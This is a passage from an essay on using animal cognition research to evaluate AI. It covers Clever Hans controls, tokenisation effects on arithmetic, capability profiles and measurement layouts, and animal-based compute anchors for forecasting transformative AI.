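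Bräuer and colleagues leave open the possibility that abilities cluster in other species, but they say nobody should assume that they cluster as ours do. How far they do is an empirical question. Mercado, in *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, doubts that the existing data are good enough to answer it. He cites a survey in which dogs performed much like wolves, cats, horses and other species chosen for comparison. He argues that if current tests can't distinguish such distant relatives, they can hardly identify the special talents of close ones. He also points out that the ecological researchers still sort minds into memory, attention and problem-solving, categories people first devised to describe themselves.

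For AI, the important part of this argument is that one skill does not always indicate others. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam observe in *What is intelligent life?* that skilful tool use in a child is a reliable sign of impulse control, some number sense and an understanding of other people's minds, because these develop together. A sea otter's tool use is not a reliable sign of these abilities, and neither is a machine's until someone shows that the same abilities go together in machines. Passing an animal task might therefore tell us a lot about a toddler's other abilities but very little about an artificial agent's, even if both have the ability being tested.

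Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and reject Macphail's attempt to separate intellect from the senses and body, which they regard as part of what evolved. Their best evidence is the primate visual system. The first visual area of a macaque's cortex is 51% of the size of ours, but the later visual areas are only 14% of the size of ours. Those later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, and it isn't obvious which of these functions are seeing and which are thinking. Barton and Barrett also note that researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never ask whether humans are wingless crows, a sign that species are still being ranked on one scale with humans at the top.

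If they are right, there may be no single ability called "object permanence" that a chick, a crow and a language model could have in different amounts, only different ways of dealing with things that go out of sight. This seems too strong for testing AI. If a model fails a hidden-object problem shown as a picture but passes the same problem described in writing, the evaluator has learned something useful about the cause of the failure, even if there is no sharp line between perception and thought everywhere in nature. But their argument is another reason to check for measurement invariance before comparing scores.

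### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the case against ranking to AI. They argue against what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI progresses from narrow systems that do one thing, through general intelligence at about the human level, to superintelligence that beats people at practically everything. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes present chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already disputed a related assumption, that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a person's.

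Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are vastly many of both, and no natural fact determines how to divide them up or how much each should count. A researcher can always choose some weights and compute a score, but another researcher can choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different score.

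The ranking of two systems can depend on how their scores are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90% on programming and 30% on tracking hidden objects, while system B scores 60% and 50%. With equal weights, A ranks higher, by 60 to 55. If tracking hidden objects counts double, B ranks higher, by about 53 to 50. Two researchers who chose different weights could agree about every score and still disagree about which system is more intelligent, so more accurate testing can't settle the question.

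They distinguish familiar from strange intelligence instead of ranking minds on one scale. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in its behavior or its underlying mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is fairly familiar and an octopus's less so, though an octopus still has to feed itself and move around in the world. AI is the strangest so far because its architecture and history differ from ours and its makers gave it its goals. We should therefore expect it to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that almost no person would make.

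Their example is image recognition, where researchers can cause a program to mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

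It follows that neither a bizarre failure nor a brilliant result on one task shows whether a system has general intelligence. In animal tests, an agent that bumps into the transparent cylinder may still be formidable at other tasks, and one that scores 100% may be good at little else. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard, because a system could become extremely capable without ever going through a humanlike stage.

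The argument about weights is sound, but it doesn't by itself rule out a useful overall ranking, because abilities may rise together. If systems that are better at programming are nearly always better at tracking objects too, most reasonable weightings will rank them in much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses more information the weaker such correlations are. They infer weak correlations mainly from the uneven talents of animals and people, so the correlations in AI systems have to be checked separately. Their forecast that machines will go on having conspicuous gaps also depends on engineering, since developers can train systems on the gaps they find.

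### What a profile can rank

Defenders of animal tasks can reasonably reply that they never needed to rank whole minds. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an AI can be radically non-human and still be comparable with people on particular dimensions, such as planning or learning. The researchers behind the animal-task competition already recommended a capability profile, with a separate result for each ability. One test could measure how many times an experimenter can swap the cups before a subject loses track of the food. A system that can follow six swaps is ahead of one that can follow two, but that doesn't show which has the better mind. Such a profile can also accommodate the nutcracker, which would get a very high mark for remembering places and separate marks for its other abilities.

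Some comparisons across abilities also remain possible. If a third system scores 95% on programming and 60% on hidden objects, it outscores both A and B under any positive weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such comparisons when they grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Cases where one system outscores another under any weights become rarer as the list of tasks grows, but they may be fairly common between successive versions of the same system, the comparison that matters most for tracking progress.

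Anyone who gives up the single scale must defend a choice of abilities and weights before saying that a system is at the level of a rat or halfway to general AI. They also cannot treat a pass on one task as evidence of other abilities merely because those abilities go together in children. The critics are right on both points, but it does not follow that animal tasks measure nothing, or that "better at tracking hidden objects" is as arbitrary as "more intelligent".

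Even a ranking on one ability has to meet Macphail's demand, since a system may follow six swaps only because it sees the cups more clearly. Meeting it is easier with AI programs than with animals. Varying the lighting, the controls and the reward took years with goldfish, and most experimenters never tried. With a program, researchers can run hundreds of versions of the same test, each on an identical copy that has no memory of the others.

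## The view that AI should borrow the methods and drop the ranking

Researchers can follow Macphail's demand to rule out differences in perception, movement and motivation without deciding whether minds have ranks. Voudouris and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt the precautions that animal psychologists developed over a century of learning how experiments mislead, but without the ladder of species. Their argument starts from what they call the cognition thesis, that learning, memory and decision-making can arise in systems with very different structures, possibly including computers. Researchers then have to test whether a particular computer has a particular ability, and they can go wrong either by crediting it with an ability it lacks or by missing one it has.

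On this view, animal tasks are still useful, but mainly for finding out what caused a system to pass or fail. This differs from the stepping-stone view, which treats a pass as showing how far the system has come.

### Crediting a subject with too much

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Hans became famous for answering questions with his hoof. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, said or wrote out a sum, Hans tapped the answer. He also seemed to handle fractions and tell the time, and he "talked" by tapping on a grid of letters. Von Osten believed in the horse's abilities, and a commission of 13 experts found no trickery.

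The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the people around the horse knew. A popular account, Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, puts Hans's success rate at 89% when von Osten knew the answer and stood in view, and at 6% when he didn't know it. People counting along tense as the taps approach the right number and relax when they reach it, and Hans had learned to stop at a slight jerk of the head or change of posture.

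Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, argues that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. It is better to use two people, one who sets up the trial but doesn't see the response, and another who sees the response but doesn't know which one is correct. Looking straight ahead and trying to keep still isn't enough, because Hans's questioners didn't know they were moving. Beran complains that animal researchers still leave such controls out. The problem also affects working animals. In one experiment, handlers of dogs trained to find drugs or explosives reported more alerts where they wrongly believed a scent was hidden.

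Voudouris and colleagues use image recognition as an AI counterpart. Neural networks can match or beat people at labelling photographs, which led to claims that they recognise objects as people do. But the subtly altered images that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss can ruin the networks' accuracy. In a well-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added faint noise, the photograph looked the same to people, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the journal version of their essay, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz conclude that these networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, and that their apparent skill misled people much as the horse's did.

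The philosopher Cameron Buckner had already questioned this reading of the evidence in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. Buckner points out that researchers have also made altered images that fool people, including a cat that often passes for a dog. People can even predict which label a network will give to an apparently meaningless image when they must choose from a list. Networks must always choose from a list, so they have no label for something that looks a bit like a gibbon but isn't one. Buckner suggests that a network's label may reflect what an image resembles, whereas people report what they think it is.

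Both essays cite the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues to support opposite conclusions. The features that people can't see also help a network to label new photographs, which seriously weakens the comparison with Hans. The horse didn't understand the sum, so he failed as soon as nobody around him knew the answer. A classifier gets its information from the picture, and it still works on ordinary photographs that nobody has labelled. Its high score is good evidence that it can recognise objects, but not that it does so the way we do, and the difference matters wherever someone might tamper with the images.

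### Crediting a subject with too little

Research on dogs shows the opposite mistake. In the invisible displacement task, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there, and then shows the dog that the container is empty. A subject that can keep track of the hidden reward should look behind the screen. Children can do this by about age two. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence.

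Later experiments showed that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that such a container lowered dogs' scores even on visible displacement tasks, in which the dog watches the reward disappear into its hiding place. Dogs normally do well on these tasks, and because the reward doesn't move while hidden, an inability to imagine hidden movement can't explain the lower scores.

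*Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reports that dogs can follow an invisible displacement and remember the hidden object well. It also reports evidence of object permanence from a violation-of-expectancy test, which measures whether an animal looks longer at an event that should be impossible. The dog doesn't have to search in this test, so the container can't lead it to the wrong place. Agreement between such different tests is stronger evidence than a high score on either one, because a shortcut that works on a search task is unlikely to work on a looking task too.

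The AI counterpart is arithmetic. Language models used to get many long sums wrong, which suggested that they had no real grasp of numbers. But a language model doesn't receive digits one at a time. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and the model receives each token as a single symbol. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. One sum therefore reached the model like this:

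830 | 208 | 0 + 352 | 945 | 6 = 118 | 315 | 36

People group digits from the right, so that units line up with units and thousands with thousands. Writing the numbers with commas makes the tokeniser do the same:

8 | 302 | 080 + 3 | 529 | 456 = 11 | 831 | 536

Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, showing the models eight solved examples before each problem. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

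They then tested other explanations on GPT-3.5. Dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas didn't help just because they are common in ordinary text. Extra spaces didn't help, and neither did separators that kept the left-to-right grouping, so the benefit probably didn't come from giving the model more steps in which to calculate. The errors also suggested that the grouping mattered. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers in the sum, the model did about equally well with and without commas. When a final carry made the answer one digit longer, its groups no longer lined up with those in the question, and accuracy without commas fell to about 8%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second group begins, was wrong.

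These models date from March 2023, so their scores don't show what language models can do now. The experiment is still a good example of how to investigate a failure. GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it received the numbers without commas and rewrote them itself before adding, which suggests that it could already add and that the usual format was hindering it.

One could object that the tokeniser is part of the system under test. It comes with the model, much as eyes come with a dog, whereas the experimenter supplied the container in the dog experiments. Anyone who gave GPT-4 these long sums without commas got a wrong answer about one time in six. Both of its scores are accurate, but one measures what the model did in ordinary use and the other measures what it could do with a small change. Anyone tracking progress needs to know which score they are plotting, because on a chart, the effect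 of a change in punctuation could be mistaken for that of a new generation of models.

### Transitive inference in a language model

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) drew on animal research to propose five principles for testing language models. Experimenters should try hard to prove themselves wrong, vary the materials, study how a subject fails as well as how often, separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism, and adapt the test to the subject.

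In several of their examples, animals passed a test for an unexpected reason. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees trained to choose the picture that matched a sample were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose instead of matching pictures as people would. Pigeons tend to memorise the answers when a matching task has only 24 pictures, but they switch to a general rule when it has hundreds. The number of test items alone can therefore change which ability a task measures.

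Rane and colleagues recommend the label "functional" for cases where only the behaviour is known. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups, and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, researchers could say that a language model has a functional theory of mind if it passes tests about people's beliefs.

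In their own experiment, Rane and colleagues tested transitive inference, which means concluding that "A is bigger than C" from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". Researchers have found behaviour of this kind in animals as different as rats and wasps. Rane and colleagues gave GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, several versions of the problem with progressively less help.

| Version | Accuracy |
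|---|---|
| Short series of letters | 100% |
| Seven animals, in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings of characters | 92% |
| Seven animals, in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven unrelated words, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback | 40% |

In the three middle versions, the prompt stated how each item compared with the next, using either "bigger than" or ">", and then asked about every possible pair. The last version was closer to an animal experiment. The model saw two words, chose one, and learned whether it was correct. The words had a hidden order from A to G, in which A was correct against B, B against C, and so on. GPT-4o learned these pairs within three to five trials. After 60 training trials, it had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. The researchers left A and G out of the new pairs because A had always been correct and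 G always incorrect, so the model could have chosen correctly without inference. GPT-4o got 40% right, roughly the same as guessing.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. The results are strong evidence that its performance depended on the wording, but they don't fully establish that it lacked the ability. When the animals were in reverse order, what the model had learned about real animals may have interfered with the information in the prompt, just as the container interfered with the dogs' search. In the last version, the model may have failed to guess that the words had an order, because feedback on pairs of words doesn't imply one. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Researchers could tell the model that there is an order in another version of the test.

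It's also unclear what a pass would show, since researchers disagree about how animals pass. Allen (2006) describes a dispute over whether transitive inference in animals is evidence of reasoning or can be explained as conditioning. Individual pigeons also seem to use different strategies. Drake University's *relational learning* page reports that damage to the hippocampus impaired only the pigeons that were not relying on the reward value of each item. If GPT-4o had matched the average pigeon, that average would have combined at least two strategies.

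### The human side of the comparison

The GPT-4o experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how well people would have done on the same prompts. Assuming that they would have got everything right would be a case of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of our own. In some comparisons of apes and children, for example, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced a stranger from behind a plastic screen. Researchers could easily treat such differences as trivial because they assumed the children didn't need the help.

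Buckner thinks a similar bias affects the common complaint that neural networks need far more practice than people do. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so an infant who spends ten minutes with a new toy gets at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain can replay the experience during sleep. A critic might count this as one example, but Buckner estimates tens of thousands.

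That count is generous, because successive views of a toy are almost identical. It also explains little of the gap between AlphaGo, which played over 100 million games of Go against itself, and its human opponent Lee Sedol, who can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Still, Buckner is right that the reference score, the human or animal result that researchers compare an AI system with, needs the same scrutiny as the AI's own score. Researchers should measure both under matching conditions wherever they can.

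### From a score to a capability profile

A dog that doesn't look behind the screen may lack object permanence or may be following the container. Researchers can't tell which from a single trial, but they can from many trials with different demands. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method called a measurement layout. The researcher describes each test item by its demands, such as how far away the food is or how long it stays hidden, and specifies how those demands should combine with a subject's abilities to produce success or failure. A program then uses the results to estimate the abilities and the uncertainty of each estimate.

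The simplest building block is:

chance of meeting a demand = σ(ability − demand)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals demand, and it approaches 100% or 0% as one exceeds the other. If a task needs two abilities and neither can make up for a lack of the other, the researcher multiplies the two chances.

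Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. An agent with a memory ability of 1 and a navigation ability of 3 has to remember where food is and then get there. With a memory demand of 0, its chance of remembering is σ(1), or 73%. With a navigation demand of 1, its chance of getting there is σ(2), or 88%, so it succeeds in about 64% of trials. If the navigation demand rises to 4, the chance of getting there falls to σ(−1), or 27%, and overall success falls to about 20%. A researcher who treated this as a memory test would conclude that the agent's memory had become much worse, although it hadn't changed.

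Agent B has a slightly worse memory, at 0.6, but a navigation ability of 6.

| Memory demand | Navigation demand | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 2 | 1 | 24% | 20% |

The two agents perform equally well on the easiest task. B does better when the route is longer, which shows that it is the better navigator, and A does slightly better when the memory problem is harder. With enough such variations, a program can estimate both memory and navigation ability even if no task tests either one alone.

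Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI competition, using 69 tasks in which the agent only had to find and reach food. They described each task by the size, distance and direction of the food. From the results they estimated each agent's navigation ability, visual ability and tendency to favour one side. They also estimated a noise level for variation that these factors did not explain.

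Two entrants, Juohmaru and daydayup, had nearly the same success rate, 54% and 52%. Juohmaru's estimated navigation ability was 2.5 out of 5.3, and its visual ability was 0.9 out of 1.9. For daydayup, the estimates were 3.5 and 0.7, which suggests it coped better with distant food and worse with small food. However, the navigation estimates have standard deviations of more than 1, so this difference is far from certain. Another entrant, Thursday, succeeded only 30% of the time and seemed to strongly favor going right, which would explain some of its failures when food was on the left.

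Burden and colleagues set aside a fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's ability profile from the rest, and used it to predict the agent's results on the tasks they had set aside. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the profiles predicted these results better than the agent's average score did. They added little for the best and worst agents, because of ceiling and floor effects.

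Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues also ran a test with agents whose abilities were known. One team invented 30 agents with particular strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a set of object permanence tasks. Another team, which hadn't seen the designs, used a measurement layout to infer each agent's strengths and weaknesses. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, and it was especially good at spotting those that had object permanence but failed for some other reason, such as a tendency to fall into lava.

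Two agents that the designers called fraudsters fooled the second team. The agents had no object permanence and went to the place where they had last seen the food. That strategy passes most of the tests. It fails in tasks based on the experiments with chicks, where the lights go out and the food changes direction in the dark, but these made up only 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence, so a few failures there hardly affected the overall estimate. Likewise, the few trials of Clever Hans in which nobody knew the answer revealed more than all his successful performances. A measurement layout can combine the results of good controls, but the researcher still has to decide which controls matter most.

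### Do the units mean the same thing for every subject?

A profile replaces one disputed scale with several, and each still needs units that are comparable between subjects. Suppose a rat and a language model both have a memory ability of four seconds. The rat has to remember a location for that long, but the model may have the whole history of the trial in its prompt, so the delay makes no difference to it. Anyone who says the two have equally good memories is ranking minds again, one ability at a time, even though the same four seconds placed different demands on them.

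Burden and colleagues' measurement layouts offer a partial answer because their units come from the tasks. Scores on many psychological tests depend instead on how other people did, so they can change when new people take the test. In a measurement layout, an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres has about an even chance of covering that distance, whoever else takes the test. Developers can therefore compare successive versions of the same system, as long as the interface stays the same.

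Comparing different kinds of subject is harder. One approach is to test them all in the same environment. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina recommend Animal-AI for directly comparable experiments on people, animals and artificial agents. This makes the tasks more alike, but people still have a lifetime of experience with objects before their first trial.

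Another approach is to choose units that depend less on bodies and senses. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines how many steps ahead a player reasons about an opponent. A player might repeat whatever has worked, might predict the opponent's next choice from earlier ones, or might also consider how the opponent will react to the player's choices. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. The third description best fit the 67 human players' choices, and the researchers could fit the same descriptions to the choices of language models.

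The prompt still made a large difference. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round, far fewer than people did. When the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 27.8, about the same as people. Scoring GPT-4.1 and people in the same unit therefore did not settle whether it was worse than people at this game or equally good.

The reply about units therefore works well for one system over time but only partly for comparisons between different systems, such as rats and language models. Before making such a comparison, researchers would need to show that the demand affects both, for example that a longer delay makes each of them fail more often. A measurement layout provides a rough check, because a subject whose failures don't follow the demands should get a high noise level. But the check can miss problems. The entrant y.yang failed in a pattern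 that the demands didn't explain, yet it passed 70% of the tasks and still got high ability estimates with only moderate noise. The same caution applies when researchers put language models into Animal-AI or give them tasks designed for rodents. If a longer delay has no effect on a model because it can reread everything that has happened, its score shouldn't go on the same memory scale as a rat's.

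## The view that animals are reference points for forecasting AI

Some forecasters use animals as reference points without needing a shared test score. They compare how much computing a brain and a machine each do, and use the result to estimate when AI could become powerful. The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Other writers treat animals as milestones that AI will pass on its way to human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned that such milestones can mislead, because the step from an ordinary person to Einstein may be tiny compared with the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

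### From brains to dates

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

Her estimate starts from the human brain, as she explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). Each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second, and each firing is roughly equivalent to one to ten FLOP. For the whole brain, this comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who did the underlying research, gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

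She then adjusted this figure for the difference between brains and machines. A transformative model wouldn't need every human ability, which might reduce the computation it needs by a factor of ten. But engineers usually do worse than evolution. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. Cotra raised her estimate by a factor of about 100 to account for this, so she estimated that the model would need ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

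Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a second. Cotra considered six ways to estimate how much more, and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
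| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that waits up to 32 years for feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low. The horizon is how long a system must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Feedback is immediate for a language model that predicts the next word, may take ten minutes for a program playing StarCraft, and takes a whole lifetime for an animal under natural selection. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

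Cotra combined these figures with trends in computer prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median estimate.

Using animals as reference points doesn't require AI to surpass them in order. Cotra told Filan that people who extrapolate from AI's past achievements disagree about which measure of progress to plot. Progress might mean doing everything a bee can do, then everything a fish, a bird and a primate can do. It might instead mean automating 0.1% of jobs, then 1%, then 10%, or acting like a baby and then a toddler. Each measure suggests a different date. Her forecast uses computation, which is easier to measure, so it avoids ranking minds, but it still needs a way to convert between brain and machine computation.

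### A test with honey bees

Animals offer a way to check that exchange rate:

1. Find a task that an animal and an AI model do about equally well.
2. Estimate how much computation each of them uses for it.
3. Assume that the same ratio holds between the human brain and a model with human-level abilities.

Or, as a formula:

computation for a human-level model = human brain's computation × (model's computation on the task ÷ animal's computation on the task)

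Cotra had cited one such match, saying that computer vision models were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked this in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost. She chose few-shot image classification, in which a learner sees only a few examples of each category before classifying new pictures.

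The bee data came from experiments that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A honey bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture. From the next chamber, it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall. Each picture had a tube beside it, and only the tube by the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, each bee learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. The experimenters kept moving the correct picture, and a control with four identical pictures showed that the bees weren't finding the sugar by smell.

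The experimenters then removed the identical picture. A bee that had seen one star-shaped flower now had to choose a different star-shaped flower over a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although nobody had trained them to match by category.

Shor compared the bees with a 2019 neural network that had scored 72.8% at sorting small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. She estimated that the bees, which scored 60% with four categories, would score about 55% with five. Other networks scored up to about 90%, but she chose the weakest on the list because its score was closest to the bees'.

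The network used about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. The bee's figure took several steps:

- A bee has about a billion synapses. If each fires 0.3 times a second and each firing is worth 10 FLOP, they do 3 × 10⁹ FLOP a second.
- It has about a million neurons. If deciding when to fire costs each one 10⁴ FLOP a second, that adds 10¹⁰.
- About a third of its neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the parts that Shor took to handle most of the vision and learning, which leaves about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP a second for the task.
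- If a choice takes five seconds, the bee uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

By this estimate, the bee used 1,000 times as much computation as the network. If the same ratio holds for the human brain, a transformative model would run on about 10¹² FLOP per second, whereas Cotra had assumed 10¹⁶. When Shor put her range into Cotra's forecast, the median moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She didn't trust the comparison enough to accept the whole shift, so she suggested 2045.

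Shor also thought the result gave some support to Cotra's method, since estimates of brain computation are uncertain by a factor of 100 and a much larger mismatch would have been more worrying. This is generous, because if a thousandfold difference counts as rough agreement, the test could hardly have counted against the method.

### What the bee comparison leaves out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the network had been built for this one task and so should need less computation than a bee, which also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. He also suspected that the bees sometimes wanted to do something else, so they might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time. He guessed that a fair comparison would shrink the ratio by a factor of 50, so that a transformative model would need 20 times less computation than a brain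 instead of 1,000 times less.

Image resolution is a further problem. Shor calculated that, from across the chamber, a bee would have seen the pictures at a resolution of about 20 × 20 pixels. One commenter wondered whether anyone could do well with so little detail, in which case the low scores might not reflect the bees' ability to learn. Shor replied that the best networks reached about 90% on pictures only slightly larger. The task is therefore solvable, but the bees' score is still hard to interpret, because they did no better when they only had to find an identical picture. This suggests that poor eyesight limited their scores. If so, Shor compared the network's ability to classify with the bees' ability to see. Macphail had complained about the same kind of confusion in comparisons of goldfish and rats.

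Prior training is even harder to equalise. Another commenter pointed out that Shor had counted only the computation for a single decision, although most of a neural network's computation goes into training. While a researcher can look up what a network has seen, nobody can measure how much knowledge of flowers the bees inherited through evolution. The more they inherited, the less we can infer from their quick learning.

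*Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* made a similar attempt with the human visual cortex. Its estimate was also far below Cotra's, and it had the same problem, because the cortex does much more than label still pictures.

Still, comparisons like these use evidence that Cotra's original adjustment lacked. She based the penalty for human engineering on examples such as comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these examples would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however good machine learning was. The bee test at least compares a brain with a real learning algorithm. To get a usable exchange rate, researchers would need consistent ratios from many such tests, with different animals and tasks.

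### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks too late, but the main reason has little to do with animals. Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2026). Her model implied that effective computation, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. After five years at those rates, developers would have roughly 230 times as much effective computation as she expected.

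She came close on spending and computer prices but made a large error on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed harder than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy improvements.

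With the newer growth rates, an updated version of the model gives a date of about 2030. The choice of anchor affects the date much less than the growth rates do. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The thousandfold ratio from the bee study equals only about three years of growth when effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year.

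Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast date, and that she would have adjusted something else if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing that estimate, since only one study of the question existed. He slightly overstated this, because Cotra's report also mentions an older survey of six fields, which she chose not to examine in detail. But that survey suggested similar or slower progress, so it wouldn't have made the date earlier.

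The economy is not yet doubling every two and a half years, so nobody can say which anchor was right. This kind of forecast also provides a date but no warning that advanced AI is close. For a warning, people have to watch what AI systems can do, which again raises the question of how far apart the levels are.

### From mouse to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought most people had a self-centred picture of intelligence, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein spaced roughly evenly along a line. To correct this, he used a chart with a long gap between mouse and chimpanzee, almost none between the village idiot and Einstein, and a lot of empty space beyond Einstein. He reasoned that any two people have nearly the same brain design, while a person and a chimpanzee differ much more.

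Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives possible dates for the two pictures. With even spacing, AI might reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an ordinary person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. With Yudkowsky's spacing, AI could still reach the mouse in 2020 and the chimpanzee in 2030, but it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

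If the chart is right, governments that wait until AI matches an ordinary person will have no time left to act. They would have to act while AI was still at an animal level, when it might not look dangerous. And if chimpanzees are also much closer to people than mice are, even a chimpanzee-level system would come too late as a warning.

Alexander found this convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Chess programs took about 50 years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually for decades, but the last part was fast. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 one had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

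He considered several explanations for the slow crossing:

- **Harmful mutations.** Grace suggested that people differ partly because each of us carries different genetic faults. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse without showing that it would be easy to make a better one. Alexander thought this explained why people vary, but not why their range should be wide compared with the distance to a mouse.
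- **Borrowed hardware.** Brains did not evolve for chess, so bad players may use theirs very inefficiently, like a child who has to build a calculator out of blocks inside a video game. But brains did evolve to recognise objects and move among them, and self-driving cars had still stalled, in his view, between the worst and the best human drivers.
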